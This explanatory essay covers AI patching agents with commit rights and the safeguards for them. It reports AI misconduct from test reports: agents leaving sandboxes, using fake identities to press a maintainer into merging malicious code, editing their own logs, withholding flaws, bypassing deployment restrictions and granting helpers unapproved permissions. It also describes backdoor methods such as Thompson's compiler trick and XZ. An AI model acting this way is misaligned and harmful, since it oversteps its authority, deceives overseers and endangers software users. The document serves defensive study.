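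Successful attacks would also tend to come in bursts, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every project that uses the same agent. David C suggests watching for failed attempts, since attackers usually have to refine their wording. This can help if someone notices the attempts, but the test issues in Cline's repository apparently alarmed no one. An attacker who can run the same model privately may do most of the refining where the maintainers can't see it.

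## What a system with commit rights could do if its goals diverged

An agent that resisted every stranger's instructions could still harm libfolio if it was working toward something the maintainers didn't want. A patching system's goals have diverged when it steadily acts toward an outcome that its operators did not choose. "Goal" means a pattern of behaviour, so the system doesn't have to be conscious or malicious. For example, a chess program works toward checkmate without caring about anything, and tries another line when its opponent blocks one.

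Training could produce such a pattern by accident, because developers train language models partly by rewarding certain results. If a company rewards its agent each time a maintainer closes a vulnerability report, the agent may learn to fix flaws, or it may learn to get reports closed. Nobody would notice the difference while the flaws were easy to fix. If libfolio's overflow were hard to fix, an agent that had learned to get reports closed might argue that it isn't a vulnerability, or write a patch that stops only the researcher's scan.

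A single faulty patch could equally be an error, so divergence would become visible, if at all, only over many patches. Ordinary mistakes vary, and they should stop once somebody corrects their cause. A diverged agent's faults would tend to favor the same outcome, and if the maintainers blocked one way of reaching it, the agent would look for another.

### What each right would allow

Read access and permission to run code in isolation would let a diverged agent learn about flaws before anyone else. If it also found a route out of the sandbox, it could attack the hospital through libfolio's overflow before the maintainers knew the overflow existed. A model can find such flaws unexpectedly. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, the model also discovered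 and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

An agent that is allowed to propose changes can try to weaken the code, though somebody has to accept the result. It might loosen a check or remove a warning and describe the change as cleanup. It can also fix only the symptom of a flaw. The mruby patch added a guard where the program crashed but didn't fix the cause. That failure was probably unintentional, but an agent whose goals had diverged could submit the same patch even if it had a better one.

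An agent with approval rights could accept such changes itself. Two copies of one model, under different accounts, can satisfy a rule that requires two approvals. But if training caused one copy's goals to diverge, the other's have probably diverged in the same way, so the second approval adds little protection.

An agent that can write to a side branch, merge changes, or build and release software could add harmful code more directly. It could also withhold selected fixes, and if it deploys patches, it could leave selected machines unpatched for another month.

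An agent whose goals had diverged would also have a reason to widen its own rights, because most goals are easier to reach with more access. It could edit workflows or use keys it comes across, but it could also just ask. For example, it might request the right to merge on the grounds that reviews are slow, which could be true even if the agent had another motive for asking.

### Flaws left open

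Suppose the agent scans libfolio, finds the overflow, and reports everything except the overflow. The code hasn't changed, so reviewers have no diff to read, no test fails, and the project's history contains nothing suspicious. If a researcher discovers the flaw a year later, the maintainers will assume the agent missed it, since scanning systems often miss flaws.

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together missed 9 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers could count the misses because they had planted the flaws. If a system had found one of the nine and withheld it, the score would have been the same, although its team might have noticed the discovery in the system's logs.

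Maintainers could plant flaws to measure how often an agent fails to report them. This works if the agent withholds flaws often, but works badly if it does so rarely or only in certain code. If the agent withholds one flaw in 10,000, a test with 100 planted flaws has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one that it would withhold. If it withholds only flaws in login code, the test won't reveal this unless maintainers plant some there.

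An agent that deliberately leaves flaws unreported can do only limited harm. The flaws must already exist, other people can still find them, and they hurt nobody until someone exploits them. But withholding reports requires no write access, so an operator can't prevent it by taking away the agent's right to merge.

### A back door missing from the source code

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a back door that nobody could find by reading source code. His lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, concerns compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an older version of the compiler to build the new one. Thompson's trick uses this:

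1. He changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that always works. The login program's own source stays clean.
2. He adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He builds this compiler, installs it as the official one, and restores the original source.
4. Anyone who now builds a compiler from the clean source gets one that contains both changes, and it puts the back door into every login program it compiles.

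Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have hidden the trick at an even lower level, in the instructions built into the hardware.

A patching agent that only proposes changes to libfolio's decoder can't plant the kind of compiler backdoor Ken Thompson described, which leaves no trace in the source code. An agent that builds and releases software could, and people reviewing its source changes wouldn't find it. Thompson's conclusion that source review can't protect against such a backdoor was slightly too strong, because someone with a second, independent compiler can build a copy of the suspect compiler for comparison, but few projects do.

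### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux distributions. From late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent patches to the project. Lasse Collin, the maintainer, worked on XZ unpaid and largely alone. In spring 2022 several accounts complained on the mailing list about his slow pace and asked for another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was a hobby. Investigators now suspect that the attacker ran those accounts. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases, according to a timeline by the programmer Russ Cox.

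Jia Tan released the back door in February 2024. Most of it was in compressed files that looked like test data. One of the instructions needed to activate it was in the release package but not in the repository, so a person who read the whole repository would have missed it. On some distributions, where the remote login service loads XZ's library, the back door let whoever held a secret key run commands on the machine.

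The preparation included small changes to other safeguards. In 2023 Jia Tan persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, to switch off a feature in its builds of XZ, which made the service less likely to detect the back door. Another change put a stray full stop into a build check, so the check always failed and the build left out a sandbox.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ and published his findings on March 29, five weeks after the first compromised release. Test versions of Debian and Fedora had included the compromised releases, but most stable distributions had not. Freund hadn't been reviewing XZ and might never have looked at it if the back door had run a little faster.

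For two years, Jia Tan's patches gave Collin no good reason to refuse more rights. A patching agent with thousands of good patches would be in a similar position. Its record is strong evidence of how often it makes mistakes, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a new right. Unlike Collin, the agent's developers can put copies of the model into thousands of invented situations and watch what it does.

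### Flawed patches from the University of Minnesota

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel reviewers would notice deliberate flaws. They used false names to submit "hypocrite commits", patches that fixed a small problem while introducing a larger one. Their paper describes three flawed patches. They said they told the maintainers about each flaw before anyone could merge it, and supplied a correct patch.

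The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated in 2021 and found five patches. It concluded that one was valid, because the researchers had misunderstood the code they meant to break, and that the maintainers had rejected or ignored the other four. By that account, the reviewers did better than the paper implied. But five patches are too few to establish a detection rate, and a reviewer who ignores a bad patch may not have noticed what is wrong with it.

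The researchers had not asked anyone's permission because, they later explained, the maintainers would then have watched for bad patches. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects. Many kernel developers thought it clearly was, since it used the time of people who had not agreed to take part. In April 2021 another member of the group submitted poor patches, which he said came from a new analysis tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another experiment and barred contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

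Reviewers do behave differently when warned of a test, but a project's leaders can consent to one without telling each reviewer when it will happen. Getting that consent would have answered most of the objections.

Kernel developers then re-reviewed 435 earlier patches from the university, a number that a patching agent can produce in a night. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. All 39 could have been honest mistakes, so a deliberate flaw among them would have been hard to recognise.

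### An agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given the agent a hacking exercise to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent went outside that network, studied the project's maintainers, opened a pull request containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it.

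Sinan Can Demir, an outside reader, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, according to SC Media. The agent used another fake account to try to discredit him and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour.

The fake accounts resemble the ones that wore down Collin, though the agent spent days on the effort instead of years. The agent could only propose changes, as any stranger can, and it wouldn't have needed to persuade anybody if it had had the right to merge them.

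AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one connected series, so they amount to only a few independent events.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents live internet access and turned off the classifiers, separate filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents had permission to download tools, but AISI never told them what else they were allowed to do online. OpenAI stresses this gap in its own account. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doesn't think this mistake fully explains the agents' behavior, because some went outside the exercise even when they had the instructions they needed.

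AISI asked the agent to solve the exercise, not to put malicious code in a stranger's project. The agent's behaviour therefore fits the definition of goal divergence, although nothing suggests that it had a hidden aim. AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to finish its task. Such an agent is most likely to overstep when something blocks its task, which for a patching agent will often be a reviewer or a missing permission.

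Smaller oversteps are common in AISI's tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in one set of hacking evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned later, the models often did not admit it.

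### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

AISI's researchers later replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers added evidence to the summary from just before the attack that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue.

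After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by asserting that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the repository contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which it took to mean that the maintainer was also an AI. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported continuing, which they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training which favours finishing tasks is responsible, but say their evidence is indirect.

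If a libfolio maintainer asked an agent whether it would ever weaken a test to get a patch merged, a sensible answer wouldn't be a safe basis for giving the agent more rights. Five of the other six models in the experiment showed some of the same gap between answers and actions.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra and other models

To find out how common such attacks are, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises, and Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each one five times in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Every exercise named a permitted target. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the agent usually began with a summary of failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the responses of every computer and person, so the agent could not reach real ones. The classifiers were again turned off.

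GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI counted attempts whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted the code, although the article describes them as completed attacks. In some runs, Astra submitted useful changes first, as Jia Tan had. Many runs ended early because the agent couldn't create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

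In the ten exercises where Astra overstepped most, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions included one more sentence, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

In those ten exercises, Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated the reply as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. An operator who sets up a similar reply so that a patching agent can keep working overnight might authorise things they would have refused.

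Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the test on eight models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

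The models also stopped for different reasons. Opus 5 and most of the newer models mainly reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open a GitHub account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because a patching agent with write access already has an account and a place to put its code.

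Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought the exercise was a game. But Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The low rates of the newest Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that somebody was testing their conduct and may have behaved well for that reason.

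The agents in all these exercises were asked to break into something, not to repair software, so an operator can't use the rates to estimate how often a patching agent would overstep.

### Oversteps in ordinary coding work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to a patching agent's job. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step in a simulation. An AI monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At Astra's rate, a company whose agents carried out 5,000 such tasks a day would see about three such flags a day.

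In two of the flagged cases, Astra changed the limits on what an agent could do:

- A user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from a branch that nobody had reviewed. The deployment script accepted only the main branch, so Astra edited the script to allow an exception and then tried to deploy.
- A user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests, open pull requests, and merge them when they met the required conditions. Astra gave the helper every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the setting that required approval for each action.

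OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish and a loose reading of instructions, which fits both cases. But whatever Astra's reason for giving the helper extra permissions, the helper would have kept them from then on.

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend, while AISI found that Astra attacked outside projects more often. Both findings can be right. In one test, OpenAI gave the agent a nearly impossible hacking problem and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent was not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Training may have suppressed some ways of overstepping more than others, and Astra's belief that AISI's exercises were fake may also have mattered. An operator can't take a low attack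 rate in one setting as evidence that a model will behave well with merge rights in another.

The system card also covers sabotage, in which a system secretly spoils its assigned work. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because its output often mentioned that it was being tested. No case in AISI's reports or the system card involves a patching agent deliberately planting a flaw in software it was supposed to fix.

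OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for release in October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with stricter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Such safeguards block some harmful actions, but they don't show that the model has stopped attempting them.

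### Recorded history, many readers and rival models

Anyone who plants flaws in open-source code takes a considerable risk of exposure. A repository records every change and the account that made it. After Freund published his discovery, people could go through everything Jia Tan had contributed to XZ and other projects. They could review an agent's contributions the same way, unless developers had committed its patches under their own names.

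Being caught once would also be more costly for an AI system than for a human attacker. If libfolio's maintainers proved that an agent had planted a flaw on purpose, every other project that used the same model would check its patches too. Suppose that reviewers, tests and scanners together have a chance q of exposing any one planted flaw, and that the agent plants k flaws. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody finds any of them is

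(1 − q)ᵏ

If each planted flaw independently has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the chance that 50 flaws all go unnoticed is about 8 percent. For a single flaw, it is 95 percent. A system that sabotages code often will therefore probably be caught, but probably not if it does so only once, where it matters most.

Public review protects open-source software less than the idea of "many readers" suggests, because most of the code has few. Openness did work when Demir read a small project's pull request and recognised malware. XZ was on far more machines, and its back door was discovered because of a slow login. Both of these cases were caught, and nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed.

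Rival models are more promising in one respect, because they can find flaws that an agent left open as well as flaws it added. A competitor's model that scans libfolio has no particular reason to withhold the same flaws, but it may still miss them. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify. If Astra had withheld those flaws, a second scan by Sol would probably not have exposed the omission. When a rival model does report a flaw that the agent never mentioned, the maintainers can fix it but still won't know whether the agent missed it or withheld it.

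## Limits that reduce the trust required

A maintainer can limit what an agent is able to do to libfolio without knowing whether the agent missed a flaw or withheld it. Many limits work the same way whatever caused a bad patch, so nobody has to work out the agent's motives. Some trust is still needed. For example, a maintainer who relies on a proof instead of an agent has to trust whoever wrote down what the proof should show.

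### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

A project can give a patching agent its own account instead of letting it work under a maintainer's login. The project can then give that account fewer rights, see what the agent did, and disable the account without locking the maintainer out.

The operator can also limit how long the agent's credentials last. A token, which works like a temporary password, can be limited to one repository and one task and set to expire after an hour. If Cline's leftover publishing key and the old key that PocketOS's agent found in a file had expired that quickly, neither would still have worked.

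A thief can still use a stolen token before it expires. A technique called DPoP makes this harder, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on advice from NIST, the US standards institute. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers.

Somebody has to run the service that issues the tokens. Google Cloud sells one that keeps agents' credentials in a central vault, according to Help Net Security. If such a service fails, the agents stop patching, and an attacker who takes it over can act as any of them.

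Separate accounts and short-lived tokens limit what an error, a manipulated agent or a diverged agent can affect. They don't restrict how the agent uses the rights it currently holds. If a stranger persuades the agent through a bug report to remove a size check, the agent makes the change from its own account with a valid token.

### Files the agent may not change

Agent A got its faulty size check into libfolio by editing the test that would have caught it. The maintainers can prevent this by setting the repository to reject any change from the agent's account to the tests, the build files, the workflows or the list of code owners. They can also run the main branch's tests instead of the agent's edited versions. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge applied a similar rule by accepting only changes to C or Java source code.

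The rule complicates security fixes, because a good one usually comes with a new test. Either somebody else writes that test, or the agent proposes it in a separate pull request for a person to review. The second option is less work, and the reviewer can judge whether the test describes the right behaviour before any patch depends on it. The rule also prevents some fixes. Snowflake's flaw was in a workflow file, so an agent under this rule could have reported it but not repaired it.

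Logs also need to be protected from the agent. In AISI's July incident, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. If the agent can't write to the log, investigators can at least rely on the log to show what it did.

Protected files stop an agent from weakening the checks, whether by mistake, at a stranger's request, or for its own ends, but they don't make the checks better. For example, the patch that rejects every scan larger than one megabyte would still pass libfolio's tests.

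### Approval by two parties

The SLSA framework covers the route from source code to finished package and has four levels for source code. At the highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. The framework defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

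If a maintainer writes the libfolio patch herself, one colleague's approval is enough. If an agent submits the same patch from its own account, two people have to approve it, because the agent doesn't count as a person. But if the maintainer submits the agent's patch under her own name, it needs only one approval, even if she hasn't read it. A project that wants two people to read an agent's work therefore also has to make the agent use its own account.

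SLSA requires reviewers to approve the final version of a change, so an agent can't add a line to a pull request after they have approved it. An agent's patch needs two approvals under the current rules, but an organisation may grant a "trusted robot" a permanent exception and let it merge changes with none. One of the framework's examples is Dependabot, which updates outside libraries. *Threats and mitigations*, a copy of the early SLSA version 0.1, was stricter and required two-person review for all changes, "even changes authored by robots".

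A trusted robot acts in explicitly defined contexts, and its "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". An ordinary update bot can meet this definition fairly easily. A patching agent that runs on a language model fits it less well, because a stranger can change the agent's behaviour through a bug report without touching its code. The definition doesn't mention the text a robot reads, so an organisation could exempt such an agent and still claim the highest level. A Linux distribution that sees this level on libfolio therefore can't assume that two people read every change.

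Two-party approval can catch errors, manipulation and deliberate sabotage, as long as the reviewers have time to read each patch. It takes more of their time than any other safeguard here, and many projects are already short of reviewers.

### Signed records and reproducible builds

Reviewers approve source code, but the hospital installs a package. A signed build record, another part of SLSA, links the package to its source. The build service records which version of the source it used and which file it produced, then signs the record. The hospital's distribution can refuse any package without a valid record.

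From the second source level up, SLSA also requires the code host to record who made each change, when they made it, and which rules the host enforced at the time. If an administrator turns a rule off, even briefly, any change made during that time breaks the rule's record of continuous enforcement, which has to restart from a later change. An agent with administrator rights could still suspend the approval rule and merge its own patch, but the records would show the gap in enforcement.

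An installer that required a signed record from Cline's own build service would probably have rejected the version that the intruder published with the leftover key. It would not have blocked a package tampered with by an attacker who used the shared cache to run code inside the release workflow, because the build service would have signed a genuine record for that package.

Reproducible builds test whether the build service built a package from its stated source. Two parties build the same source separately, with the same tools, and compare the results bit by bit. Developers first have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as the time of day and the order in which files are listed, which can take a lot of work in a large project. After that, any difference needs an explanation. If an agent with the right to build and release added a back door to libfolio's package but not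 to its source, an outsider's build wouldn't contain it.

Regenerating the release package from the repository would have caught only part of the XZ Utils attack. Anyone who did this could have noticed the one instruction that was only in the release. But the part hidden in the test data was also in the repository, so an honest rebuild would have reproduced it exactly.

Both builders might also use the same infected compiler, which is the danger that Ken Thompson described. David A. Wheeler's answer, set out in his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, needs a second compiler from an unrelated source:

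1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source describes, although its machine code will differ from the suspect's.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect was honestly built from this source by a copy of itself, the two files should match bit for bit.

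If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick, the files will differ. The unrelated compiler may have bugs, or even a back door of its own, as long as these don't affect this compilation in the same way. Wheeler carried out the test on GCC, the compiler that builds much of Linux. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

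A second approval or a second compiler helps because it is likely to catch what the first one missed. An AI model that writes, tests and reviews the same patch may repeat one misunderstanding at every step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper without new experiments, adapts a 1980s model to measure this.

For each situation x, let b(x) be the chance that the author writes a flawed patch, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the flaw. On average, the share of all patches that are flawed and get through is

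E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all situations. The first part is what people usually calculate when they multiply two error rates. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the checker tends to be weak in the same situations as the author.

Suppose an agent writes 800 easy patches and 200 hard ones. It gets 5 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones wrong, producing 40 flawed easy patches and 60 flawed hard ones. An AI reviewer misses 10 percent of the flaws in easy patches and 60 percent of those in hard ones, so it lets through 4 flawed easy patches and 36 flawed hard ones, or 40 of the 100. Its average miss rate across all 1,000 patches is 20 percent, which would suggest that it lets through only 20.

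A second AI reviewer with the same weak spots helps much less than its average suggests, even if it judges each patch afresh.

| Checks | Flawed patches expected from the average miss rate | Flawed patches that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One AI reviewer | 20 | 40 |
| Two AI reviewers with the same weak spots | 4 | 22 |
| One AI reviewer and a different kind of check that misses 20 percent of both easy and hard flaws | 4 | 8 |

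Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual number to the expected number ρ (rho). For the single reviewer it is 40 divided by 20, or 2. Maintainers can estimate it by dividing the rate at which the reviewer misses the agent's flaws (40 percent here) by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted across all kinds of patches (20 percent). A ratio near 1 means the agent and the reviewer fail independently. The estimate depends on the quality of the planted flaws, and it goes out of date whenever either model changes.

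An agent trying to get flaws past the reviewer could get more through than these averages suggest by putting flaws only in hard patches, where the single reviewer would miss 60 percent of them.

The evidence so far comes from comparing programs written by different models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, whose results Ghanem summarises, had coding agents using 23 models write 48 programs to one specification. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a second study, Nogueira and colleagues found that combining five programs improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Both studies are preprints, and nobody has yet measured the whole chain of writing, reviewing and attacking.

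Models from different families seem to fail differently. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts read 20 failed attempts from each of six models. Kimi-K3 left out any defence the task didn't spell out, and when one of its own tests revealed a security problem, it argued that the test was too strict. Claude Fable 5 tended to reproduce published code, including the vulnerability. A reviewer from another family might catch either problem, although the benchmark tested how the models write code, not how they review it. Ghanem warns that a different vendor's name is weak evidence of independence, since most vendors train on the same public code.

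An easier measure is to keep the checker from seeing the author's work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent can inherit a misunderstanding by reading the first agent's code, reasoning or tests. The libfolio maintainers could give the testing agent only the bug report and the description of the file format. It is unclear whether this is enough when both agents run on the same model. People can lose their independence in the same way, so Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

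An attacking agent is a useful checker because a working exploit proves the software is still vulnerable, whoever wrote the exploit. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set a repairing agent against an attacking one. In 92 of 524 test intervals after a patch had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. In one round, the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. But an attacker may find nothing because it shares the patch author's blind spot.

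### Machine-checked proof

A proof can replace trust in an agent for one stated property of the code. For libfolio, a proof might show that the decoder never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, whatever file it opens. This would include the scan with the eight special bytes that switch off the size check.

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how someone can accept code from a stranger on this basis. Applied to a patching agent, it would work like this:

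1. The maintainers publish a rule that the code must obey, such as the one about memory.
2. The agent writes the patch together with a proof that the patched code obeys the rule.
3. A program on the maintainers' side works out from the code exactly which statement would have to be true for the rule to hold.
4. A small proof checker goes through the agent's proof of that statement line by line, and the maintainers reject the patch if any step is invalid.

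Checking a proof that a patch obeys a rule is routine, even when finding the proof is very hard. Maintainers who run the check don't need to know who wrote the code or why. If somebody alters the patch before it reaches them, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the rule.

The best-known proof for a large piece of working software concerns seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification describes. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work. At the same ratio, curl's 176,000 lines of code would need about four million lines of proof.

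The seL4 team also listed what its proof assumed. As Ghanem notes, the proof depends on the specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the boot code. Later work extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. Users also have to trust the proof checker, but it is a much smaller program than the agent, and several people can write their own versions and compare the results.

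The specification is the hardest part to replace. A person can specify that libfolio must stay inside its memory without understanding image formats. But a full specification would have to define the correct image for every valid letter, and if its author misunderstood the format, the proof would show only that the code matches that misunderstanding. A proof about memory also doesn't prevent a clerk from opening another department's files, because only the hospital's own rules forbid that.

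AI may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust, and the best agent completed more than 80 percent. But human experts had designed those systems to be proved correct and had written the specifications, and nobody has done either for most C libraries. Software checks machine-written proofs, so nobody has to read them, however long they are. This makes writing proofs unusually well suited to an agent that nobody fully trusts.

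The agent must not be able to change the rule. Proof tools usually let a programmer mark a statement as assumed, and an agent that can't finish a proof could assume the missing step or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. The specification and the list of permitted assumptions should therefore be kept in the protected files.

### Rewriting in a memory-safe language

In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler and the running program enforce the rule about memory. If libfolio were written in Rust, the oversized scan would normally produce an error or stop the program, and the attacker couldn't overwrite anything. This also removes most of the harm from withheld reports, because an agent can't leave a buffer overflow open if the language prevents it.

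Rewriting libfolio in a new language means replacing every line, so reviewers no longer have a small diff to check, and the new code may decode some old letters differently. If an agent does the rewrite, the maintainers have to accept more of its code at once than in years of ordinary patches. They can compare the two versions on old letters, but they will have to trust the agent a good deal before the new language begins to protect them. The new language's compiler may also not support the processors in some devices that use libfolio.

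Projects can avoid much of this by using the safer language only for new code. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, mainly through this approach. The old C code remains, and it may contain the flaw that an attacker needs. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections, so a project should review an agent's patch more closely if it contains any.

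The table compares the safeguards. "Limits" means that the safeguard reduces the damage without preventing the bad action.

| Safeguard | Error | Manipulation | Goal divergence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own account and short-lived credentials | Limits | Limits; stolen keys soon expire | Limits | A service to issue credentials |
| Protected files | Stops changes to the checks | Stops changes to the checks | Stops changes to the checks | Other people must handle tests and build files |
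| Two-party approval | Catches some flaws | Catches some flaws | Catches fewer if the agent disguises them | Reviewers' time |
| Signed build records | Little effect | Stops packages from outside the official build | Exposes some rule changes and unofficial packages | Users must check the records |
| Reproducible builds and double-compiling | Catches some build faults | Exposes tampering after review | Exposes tampering after review | Removing all variation; a second compiler |
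| Checker from another family | Catches some shared mistakes | Helps if the same text doesn't steer both | Helps if the checker's goals haven't diverged too | A second system, and measuring its independence |
| Machine-checked proof | Stops any breach of the proved property | The same | The same | Writing the specification and proof |
| Memory-safe language | Stops most memory flaws | The same, outside marked sections | The same, outside marked sections | Very large changes to old code |

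### Official guidance on write access

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It tells organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

One example in ASD's document is an agent that installs patches and can write to the whole file system of every company device. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs and nothing checks whether this person may ask for that. The document also warns that an agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts, and that an agent might conceal vulnerabilities it finds.

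The agencies recommend most of the access limits described above, including a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire when the job is done, and no write access to logs. Agents may not change their own privileges. A person has to approve actions that would do serious harm if they went wrong, and the operator, not the agent, decides which actions those are. For actions with moderate stakes, ASD accepts approval by several agents, which is reasonable only if somebody has measured how often those agents fail together.

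The document also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep them from merging a patch into a library that hospitals use, and perhaps from writing the patch. July advice on agents in cyber defence (ASD, 2026) is more permissive. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's privileges later. In August, after an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) again warned individuals against giving agents broad access or decision-making authority.

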